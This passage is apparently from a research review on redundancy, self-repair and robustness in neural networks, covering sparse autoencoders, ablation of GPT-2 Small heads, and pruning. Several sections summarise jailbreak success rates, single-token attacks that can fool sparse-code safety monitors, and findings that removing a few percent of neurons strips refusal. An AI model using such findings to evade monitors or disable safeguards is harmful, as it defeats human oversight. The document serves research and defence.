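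Sparsity itself is therefore not the reason these codes fail. The researchers estimate, ignoring constant factors, that searching for a sparse code can recover 100 active concepts out of a million from a layer with about 920 dimensions. A linear probe would need about 20,000 dimensions, and a typical language model has around 4,000. They tested real language models only on familiar kinds of data, because no public benchmark holds out combinations of known concepts for testing. On Gemma-2-2B, their method averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for the raw activations and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder.

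### Unfamiliar inputs activate extra features

Suresh and colleagues measured how unfamiliar input affects the number of active features. They trained a small GPT-2 model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, trained sparse autoencoders on its activations, and added typos to test stories. The number of different features active in a story rose steadily with the number of typos, and was nearly 30% higher than for clean text when every word had a typo.

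Larger models showed a similar pattern. When 5% of the words in MMLU, a set of exam questions, contained typos, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. The researchers could inspect activations only in Llama, where the number of active features rose as accuracy fell.

Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers from the strange input. The count could also rise because the autoencoder, trained on ordinary text, needs more features to describe an unusual activation. Interference between overlapping features could also cause the increase, as Gorton and Lewis suggested for attacked images. A rise in the count as accuracy falls doesn't show which explanation is right.

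The increase can be useful as a warning whatever its cause. Suresh and colleagues combined it with the reconstruction error in one score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median squared reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which feature i was active. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its value. The small model handled typos better when the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring text than when they used the lowest-scoring text. They did not use an autoencoder that always keeps exactly k features, because its number of active features can't rise.

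A deliberate change to the input can also make the sparse code misleading. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that replace or add a single token. In most of the scenarios they tried, these attacks manipulated the sparse code without notably affecting the model's own activations. In one example, changing one token doubled the overlap between the active features of two unrelated texts. Thresholds may be part of the reason, since a small change can move a feature from just below zero to just above it. The model itself may be no less robust in such cases, but a safety monitor that relies only on the sparse code could miss a harmful request or raise a false alarm.

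### Replacing activations with a simpler version

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested how a model behaves when it runs on simplified activations. They trained two-layer transformers to match brackets of 20 types nested up to ten deep. A transformer's attention compares one token's query with other tokens' keys, all of which are lists of numbers, to determine which tokens to draw information from. They reduced the second layer's queries and keys to their few strongest directions, calculated from training data.

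The simplified model, which kept only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The discarded directions evidently looked unimportant only because the model hardly needed them for familiar patterns.

Another simplification, which used no data, made each token draw only on its single best match. This had almost no effect except on brackets nested deeper than in training, where the original model was about 75% accurate and the simplified one did slightly better. Simplification can therefore make a model look either worse or better on new data than it is.

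The same problem appeared in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The simplified versions matched the original models less well on the new languages, especially for predictions that depended on using one feature precisely. The effect was weaker when several nearby cues contributed to a prediction, which fits the usual argument for redundancy.

### Does a sparse autoencoder protect against jailbreaks?

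A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model fulfil a request it would normally refuse. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted an existing sparse autoencoder into one layer of each of six language models, usually near the middle, so that later layers received only the autoencoder's reconstruction of that layer's activations. They left the models' weights unchanged. To find jailbreaks, they ran an automated search for extra text that made harmful answers more likely. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

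When the gradient-based search targeted the same version of the model that the researchers then tested, the median attack success rate was 55% without the autoencoder and 19% with it. For a search that does not use gradients, the rate fell from 19% to 10% with the autoencoder. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model fulfilled under the gradient-based search. A "reused attack" was designed for the ordinary model, and a "new attack" was designed for the version with the autoencoder.

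| Model | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Autoencoder, no attack | Autoencoder, reused attack | Autoencoder, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| LLaMA 8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| LLaMA 70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

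The autoencoder seems to protect the models partly by making the search for attacks harder. On both LLaMA models, attacks designed for the version with the autoencoder did worse than attacks reused from the ordinary model, even though the attacker had more relevant information. Saiyed and colleagues also found that the search made less progress on LLaMA 8B with the autoencoder in place. Tripling the length of the search raised the success rate of attacks on the ordinary LLaMA 8B from 24% to 64% on a sample of 50 requests, so the original search had evidently stopped well before it found the strongest attacks. However, longer searches against the ordinary models did not produce attacks that worked better against the versions with the autoencoder.

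A determined attacker would try every attack, so we can take the highest of the three autoencoder figures for each model. The median is then 25%, still less than half the 53% for the ordinary models. But the attacker could do better by choosing an attack separately for each request or searching for longer.

Without an attack, the overall share of plain harmful requests that the models fulfilled fell from 30.9% to 16.0%, although it rose for LLaMA 8B. A harder search for attacks can't explain that drop. The autoencoder might make models refuse more often, or it might damage their ability to write any useful answer, since even a model that produced only gibberish would have an attack success rate of zero.

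One result suggests that lost ability plays a part. On 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, a test for typical refusal phrases counted about 96% of the ordinary models' answers as successful attacks and about 97% with the autoencoder, so the autoencoder didn't make the models refuse noticeably more often. A classifier that detects harmful answers counted 23% as successful without the autoencoder and 16% with it. Less useful answers would produce this pattern, but the differences are uncertain, and a third test found only a small drop.

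Saiyed and colleagues report no scores on ordinary tasks such as exam questions or programming, so the effect on ordinary performance is unknown. They discuss a trade-off with clean performance, but they measure clean performance by how often the model fulfils harmful requests without an attack. Testing the same models on harmless questions would help distinguish protection against attacks from general damage to the model. Adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error would also help, by showing whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

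The same uncertainty affects their results on sparsity. They varied the number of active features in Gemma 9B and reused attacks that were designed for the ordinary model and had succeeded against it 77.3% of the time.

| Average active features | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9 |
| 36 | 3.2 |
| 68 | 14.4 |
| 138 | 15.6 |
| 310 | 21.2 |

Sparser codes blocked more attacks, but most of the drop in attack success had already occurred with 310 features. The code with 11 features also discards the most information, so it is the most likely to reduce the model's ability. In LLaMA 8B, attack success rose from 0.5% to 2.3% as the number of active features increased from 32 to 256, a difference of about four requests out of 218.

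Robustness also depended on the autoencoder's position. With the autoencoder near the end of Gemma 9B, attacks still succeeded 51% of the time. In a fourth type of model, Qwen2.5-7B, protection against reused attacks ranged from none at one position to complete at another.

### Networks trained with sparse weights

A sparse autoencoder describes a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead made the networks themselves easier to read by changing how they trained them. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

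They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. They removed parts by fixing each one's output at its average value. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

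Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed total size, sparser weights made the model easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models improved this trade-off. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models.

Researchers used one circuit to predict a failure in the model. The circuit distinguishes nested lists from flat ones by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checking whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit can tell them apart. After 20 tokens, two brackets give only 0.1, so the circuit treats the nested list as flat. The model did make this mistake on long lists. Dense models of similar ability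 made it too, so sparse weights did not cause it, and the dense models' extra connections did not provide a working backup here.

Gao and colleagues sometimes simplified a circuit further by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and strengthening the others to compensate. They thought this redundancy was probably harmless. That may be true for the task, but testing on the task's usual examples couldn't reveal a part that takes over only on unusual ones. The deletions changed their description of the circuit, not the model.

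Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people can understand single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little.

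A weight counted as interpretable only if a short rule explaining it worked reliably on ten new samples of text. By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and 9.6% in another group's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models therefore still lacked a reliable short explanation.

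The new samples came from the same distribution as the text used to write the rules. Neither paper reports a systematic comparison of sparse and dense models under distribution shift, so these results don't show whether readable weights make a model less robust. The small gains that Wu and colleagues found for sparse image classifiers are weak evidence here, because those networks kept at least 60% of their connections in the main comparisons.

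### Keeping only stable parts of a circuit

The choice of examples can strongly affect which parts a circuit includes. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give a way to find the parts that don't depend on a few particular examples. To find a circuit for crocodiles in an image classifier, for instance, they do the following:

1. Start with a set of crocodile photographs and any existing method for finding circuits.
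2. Make 1,000 smaller sets by deleting each photograph with a probability of 60%.
3. Find a circuit with each set.
4. Keep a part if there is enough evidence that random deletions would leave it in the circuit more than 95% of the time. Drop every other part, including those that appear in some circuits but not others.

They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, a part that passes this test would still pass after up to r changes to the original set, where

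r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here τ is the required share of circuits, p is the deletion probability, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the result is 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one photograph. Other settings can cover more changes.

The researchers found circuits for 100 ImageNet categories in a ResNet-101 classifier, then switched off everything outside each circuit. The table gives the percentage of images the network classified correctly. OOD-CV contains images of familiar objects in unusual conditions, such as strange poses.

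| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| ImageNet-A | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| OOD-CV | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| ImageNet-C | 57 | 72 | 92 |

The certified circuits kept between 27% and 42% of the network's channels, fewer than the ordinary circuits did. This is weaker evidence that removing unstable features improves robustness than it first appears, because each circuit classified only images from its own category. A crocodile circuit that labeled every photograph "crocodile" would score 100%, since the scores don't count false alarms. The full network, by contrast, has to choose a category without any advance information about which circuit to use. The researchers also reported each method's accuracy at the circuit size that worked best on each test set, which favors the circuits further.

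Their language results are less vulnerable to the first objection. In one GPT-2 task, the model has to choose which of the people named in a sentence should complete it, so giving the same answer every time would not work. On a harder version with shifted prompts, the full model was 79% accurate, while the ordinary circuit reached 85% and the certified circuit 91%, each using about 30% of the connections. Here, removing parts of the network did seem to help under a shift, although the task is narrow.

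Pictures of the removed features suggest why. In the circuit for digital watches, the features the researchers kept responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the unstable ones responded to hands and wrists. Removing those should help when a watch is lying on a table, but it could hurt when glare hides the face and the wrist is one of the few remaining clues.

Stability across subsets of the training photographs also differs from stability under a shift. If nearly every car photograph includes a road, the road detector will appear in nearly every circuit and pass the test. The method can remove features that depend on a few unusual examples, but it can't identify a misleading cue that all the examples share.

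## What happens when internal components fail

A network can also lose parts through memory faults or deliberate ablation while its inputs stay the same. Redundancy should help most directly here, since a spare can do the job of a part that fails. But a damaged network can also keep working for reasons unrelated to redundancy.

### Removing units from image classifiers

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) switched off units in random order by fixing their outputs at zero, and measured accuracy as they switched off more. They compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. Both kinds started at nearly 100% accuracy on their training data, but the memorizing networks lost accuracy faster.

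Networks trained on correct labels also varied in how well they tolerated the removal of units. Across 192 CIFAR-10 classifiers with 96 different training settings, those that kept more accuracy as units were removed also did better on ordinary test images (a rank correlation of 0.914).

Dropout should prepare a network for losing units. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. These networks lost very little training accuracy until the share of missing units reached the rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorized shuffled labels soon began to fail. Those trained on correct labels held up much better, and about equally well at all three rates.

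Morcos and colleagues propose that a memorizing network can withstand dropout by making just enough copies of each feature. A fixed number of copies helps less as more units are removed, because the chance of losing every copy rises. The table gives this chance for random removal.

| Units removed | One copy | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
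| 60% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output during training, made CIFAR-10 networks substantially more tolerant of losing units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that both batch normalization and dropout reduced the harm to the category most affected by removing a single unit. However, the dropout network was 2% less accurate and had far fewer units that people could interpret. Spreading information over many units protects a network against losing any one of them, but makes each unit harder to interpret.

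### Random parts of a layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured how much of a layer's information is available in a random part of it. They kept a random subset of neurons from the layer just before the output and trained a new linear classifier on it. The table shows the percentage of neurons they could discard while keeping, on average, 90% of the full layer's accuracy. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, and each column is a new task.

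| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90 | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95 | 80 | 80 | 95 |

About 205 random neurons from ResNet-50 are enough to distinguish the ten categories of CIFAR-10, but distinguishing 102 kinds of flower takes about 1,640. So most of the neurons that look redundant on the first task are needed for the second.

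Nanda and colleagues call this pattern diffused redundancy, because it doesn't matter much which neurons remain. The redundancy depended on the layer's width. When they trained a ResNet-50 with only eight neurons in this layer, it needed about 90% of them. Dropout rates from 10% to 80% made almost no difference, which surprised them, and they suspect that any sufficiently wide layer develops such overlap. Most of the lost accuracy came from a few categories, much as it did in Hooker and colleagues' pruned networks.

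These figures measure what information survives, not how well a damaged network performs. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for every subset, but a network in use has to keep its old weights. If a network averages two identical cues and one drops to zero, its estimate is half what it should be, even though a refitted classifier would recover the right answer.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

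Much of the research on damage to language models uses one small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, does this. They focused on its 144 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that each carry information forward from selected earlier tokens. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". It averaged 3.56.

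Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They found three attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output, which they called name movers. They removed all three by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about other people. The difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads started to supply the name. They identified the eight most influential of these and called them backup name movers.

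The backups differ from the originals. Before the removal, four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John". This is closer to degeneracy than to pure redundancy. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, add that the backup heads also copy names in other kinds of text, even when the model is intact.

### Direct and total effects

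When a model compensates for damage, two ways of measuring a component's importance give different answers. The direct effect is what a component's own output contributes to the final score, with every other component held at its normal value. The total effect is how much the score changes when the component is removed and all later components respond. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two:

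self-repair = change in score − change in the component's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

*The Hydra Effect* measured this gap in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, an attention layer slightly further on sometimes contributed more. Some of the later MLP layers, which process each token separately, normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was gone. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

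Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout during training produced the backup heads. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout but still repaired itself, so dropout can't be the only cause. Its self-repair is puzzling because a deployed model never loses a whole layer. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that keep working when a component fails.

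### Compensation without a spare

Rushing and Nanda extended these tests to single heads, several model families and ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Removing a head sometimes even raised the score of the right word.

Normalization accounts for part of the recovery after an attention head is removed. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides its final list of numbers by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that measure, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, of which a head contributes 0.5. If removing the head scales up the rest by 2%, the new score is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets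 around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that the figure is rough.

Another part of the repair came from neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

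McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a word's score when earlier parts of the model predict it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head makes a second "love" less likely and "war" more likely. In the Mary and John task, this head and a similar one subtract from the score of "Mary". When the name movers are removed, the two heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less, and this change explained 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads instead pay more attention to "Mary" when the name movers aren't already copying it.

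### Counterweights that were there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like repair is generally the release of an opposing influence that was already present. They varied the size of the intervention because an experiment that only compares "present" with "removed" can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion.

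They had four chat models judge whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner, a dose of λ sets it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about the verdict, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. Ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose its size. If the neuron is at 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false opposite, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, so a researcher who meant to delete the signal would instead reverse it and double its strength.

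At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the correct verdict. They describe the result with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that remains at a dose of zero, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the main signal weakens. One with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Components whose weights lined up more closely with the main neurons' outputs tended to have steeper slopes, as expected if the response is built in.

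The table shows the results of applying the published lines to one counterweight from each model, averaged over true and false statements. A negative number means the component works against the correct verdict.

| Model | Signal intact (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.94 | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
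| Mistral 7B | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |

When the main signal is removed, all four components still push against the correct verdict, but less strongly than before. This makes the score fall less, even though none of the components has replaced the main signal. A model can therefore show a lot of apparent self-repair without having a second way to reach the answer, which a spare component would provide. Components that push against the correct answer may still be useful for other reasons. McDougall and colleagues found that the suppressing head they studied improves GPT-2 Small's predictions on ordinary text.

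The straight line is an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½, where it explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This makes a sudden switch unlikely for most of the components. But joining the nearest measured points reduced the squared error to about a quarter, so the true responses curve slightly. Beyond a dose of −1 they level off, and the line no longer applies. The main experiments also cover just one task, with components chosen because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

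Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on a task whose circuit in that model others had already mapped. They applied doses to two of the name mover heads and measured ten later heads in the circuit. Seven of the ten followed the law, including five of the backup heads, and all seven had negative slopes. The suppressing head had by far the steepest slope (−0.89), while the backup heads' slopes were between −0.02 and −0.13.

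Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. However, a negative slope does not rule out a backup. A head with an "own" value of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1 follows the law exactly and still acts as a backup, since it contributes nothing when the signal is intact and 0.1 when it is gone. The law shows that the response is gradual and built in, but whether a component can replace another depends on both its "own" value and its slope.

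The double-deletion test that biologists use on duplicate genes suggests that GPT-2 Small has some real backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

### What ablation can hide

Self-repair makes it harder to find out which components matter. If a component has a good backup, removing either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant. Gong and colleagues prove that if a backup is completely inactive in the intact model, no score based on the intact model and one component at a time can distinguish that backup from a component that does nothing.

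They therefore measured each head's effect before and after removing the three name movers, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best standard method they tried on the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups (AUC 0.40), so the method works only if the researcher already knows which components to remove first.

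Judged only by performance on ordinary sentences, an explanation that leaves out the backup heads can look better than a more complete one. Wang and colleagues tested a small circuit without the backup or suppressing heads by switching off everything outside it. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while that of their more complete circuit of 26 heads was off by 0.46.

The difference appeared after removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. An explanation that includes everything relevant should predict how the model behaves both before and after damage. The small circuit failed this test when whole groups of heads were removed, because it lacked the full model's backups. The larger circuit passed, but a search for the worst combinations of heads still found gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, almost as large as the full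 model's entire logit difference.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about finding the main parts of a circuit. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter much more than the rest, so the most important ones still stand out. The risk is greater for borderline components and for anyone who needs a complete list, such as a researcher looking for every part that helps a model refuse harmful requests.

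Removing several features together can also have less effect than the sum of removing each one alone. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. He used a sparse autoencoder to find features, removed related ones alone and together, and measured the effects on features in a later layer. Removing two together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three from the same biological pathway had 0.59 times the sum. If each feature alone has an effect of 1, two together have an effect of about 1.5 and three about 1.8. The combined effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of the measured cases.

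Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, but backups produce the opposite pattern. When components back each other up, removing them separately looks harmless and removing them together is harmful, as in the yeast genes and GPT-2 Small. A combined effect smaller than the sum can arise when features form a chain, because breaking a second link does no further damage. The experiment shows that the features' effects overlap, but not that one feature can replace another. The order of removal also matters. Removing the third feature in a group often had almost no further effect once the first two were gone, so a researcher who removed it last would have thought it unimportant.

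The same study shows that tracing only some features can miss central ones. Kendiukhov's earlier work had traced only 30 features per layer, choosing those with the clearest biological meaning. When he traced all 4,065 active features in one layer, 8 of the 20 with the most connections had no known meaning. He suggests that the model may tolerate losing most features but be fragile if someone targets the few highly connected ones, although he did not test this.

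### Does tolerance of damage carry over to changed inputs?

Morcos and colleagues found a strong correlation between tolerance of unit removal and test accuracy. This result applies only to images from the training distribution, and they left shifted data to future work.

Nanda and colleagues come closest to linking internal redundancy with resistance to attacks. They could discard far more neurons from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than from an ordinary one before accuracy on new tasks dropped. In the adversarially trained network, any two random 10% samples of neurons carried similar information (about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the ordinary network needed 20% samples to reach the same similarity. But Dangarikar and Merkel found that an adversarially trained digit classifier failed sooner than an ordinary one when weights were stuck at zero. The results may differ because Nanda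 and colleagues refitted the final classifier after each removal, while Dangarikar and Merkel left the damaged network as it was. Adversarial training might spread information across many neurons without making the output layer robust to losing some of them.

The extra overlap may also come from having fewer distinct features. In Nanda and colleagues' networks, a large enough random subset of neurons did about as well as the same number of the layer's strongest directions, so most of the useful variation lay in relatively few directions. If adversarial training discards fragile features, as it did in the toy models of superposition, the neurons could carry more copies of the features that remain. Such a network would tolerate losing neurons well, but it would have fewer alternatives if a new kind of input made those features unreliable.

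Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 Small, which reduced its logit difference by 5%. They then tested the intact model with a second mention of Mary, inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John did no harm. The sentence about Mary probably disrupts the step in which the model identifies the name that has already appeared twice. The backup heads duplicate the last step, copying a name to the output, so they can't correct a wrong choice of name.

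## Pruned language models and the concentration of safety behaviour

GPT-2 Small can still complete the sentence about Mary without its three name mover heads. Engineers who compress modern language models remove far more than three heads, often whole layers. Multiple-choice tests can miss severe damage caused by this pruning.

In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed either eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B without retraining it. The table gives scores in percent.

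| Test | Full model | Without eight attention layers | Without eight MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (average of five tests) | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Text generation (average of five tests) | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| School maths, one of the generation tests | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

Guessing would score about 40% on the multiple-choice tests. With eight MLP layers removed, the model therefore kept about five-sixths of its advantage over guessing, but it could hardly write a correct answer.

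To explain the difference, He and colleagues follow the damage through the last steps of the computation:

1. The layers produce a list of numbers for the current position in the text, called an embedding.
2. A matrix turns the embedding into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks the next token from them.

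The softmax gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the token's logit and T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Removing one layer usually left the embedding and the logits pointing in almost the same direction as before, but it often changed the probabilities a great deal. For small changes, He and colleagues show that the distance between the old probabilities p and the new ones q is about

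KL(p‖q) ≈ Var(Δz) / 2T²

where Δz is the change in each logit, and likely tokens count most in the variance. Suppose three tokens have logits of 20, 19 and 10, and pruning changes them to 19, 20 and 10. The cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.999, but at a temperature of 1 the first token's probability falls from 73% to 27%. (The softmax adds no error of its own here. The change that matters is already in the logits, and cosine similarity hardly registers it.)

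A multiple-choice test compares the scores of a few answer letters once. Pruning often left their order unchanged, even when the model's most likely tokens changed. In text generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so one bad choice affects everything after it. If each token had a 1% chance of derailing the answer, only 37% of 100-token answers would stay on track.

Retraining can repair some of the damage from pruning. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small chat models. The models' ability to call software tools and solve maths problems fell to at most 7% of its original level. After retraining on a million tokens, tool use recovered to 54–97% of its original level, but maths recovered to only 15–38%. The retraining data resembled the tests, so recovery on other tasks may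 be weaker.

### Narrow safe ranges

In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested how much pruning a smart-home assistant can tolerate. They pruned four models, retrained each pruned version on the same data, and tested it on more than 19,500 requests, such as dimming a particular light. Three of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights. The fourth was a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only eight of them.

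At 10% pruning, seven of the eight combinations of dense model and pruning method lost less than 0.6% accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply with more pruning. At 50%, the dense models' accuracy had fallen by an average of 21 points for the type of action, 24 for the device, 14.5 for which setting to change and 21 for the new value. A heavily pruned assistant is therefore somewhat more likely to identify correctly that a light should be dimmed than which light to dim or by how much.

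The mixture-of-experts model tolerated much more pruning. Removing 70% of its experts shrank it from 35 billion parameters to about 12.5 billion and lowered accuracy by 0.37%, which was within chance variation. But the two kinds of pruning aren't equivalent, because each token still passed through eight experts, so the computation per token hardly changed. Many of the deleted experts may have served other subjects or languages. In that case they were irrelevant to smart homes rather than redundant, and the model might fail on a broader set of requests.

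The dense models' performance held up at first as pruning increased, then dropped sharply. Redundancy can produce this pattern, because performance holds up until the last redundant component is gone. A good result at 10% pruning is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform at 20%, and a developer has to measure where the drop begins.

Even when the average stays flat, the outcomes of individual requests can change. As Zhang and colleagues removed between 0% and 90% of the experts, the outcome changed at least once for 14% of the requests in one dataset and for 34% of the requests that the assistant could only partly carry out. Some of these requests were borderline before any pruning. When the researchers ran the unpruned model three times with random sampling, 18% of the partly executable requests had mixed outcomes. An outcome also has more chances to change across ten pruning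 levels than across three runs, so pruning may account for only part of the difference between 18% and 34%.

Heavy pruning also made one dense model refuse valid commands. Before pruning, it refused 7.7% of the commands it could have carried out. At 50% pruning, it refused 56% with one method and 81% with another. The same two versions correctly took no action on 87% and 99.9% of impossible requests, so a test that used only impossible requests would have made them look reliable.

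### A small part of the model can control refusal

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in the last stages of training. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that found that the regions critical to safety make up only about 3% of a model's weights. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) cites several studies in which removing 1% to 5% of a model's neurons seriously weakened refusal but had little effect on its general abilities. General benchmarks consist of harmless questions, so a model can keep its scores after it stops refusing harmful ones.

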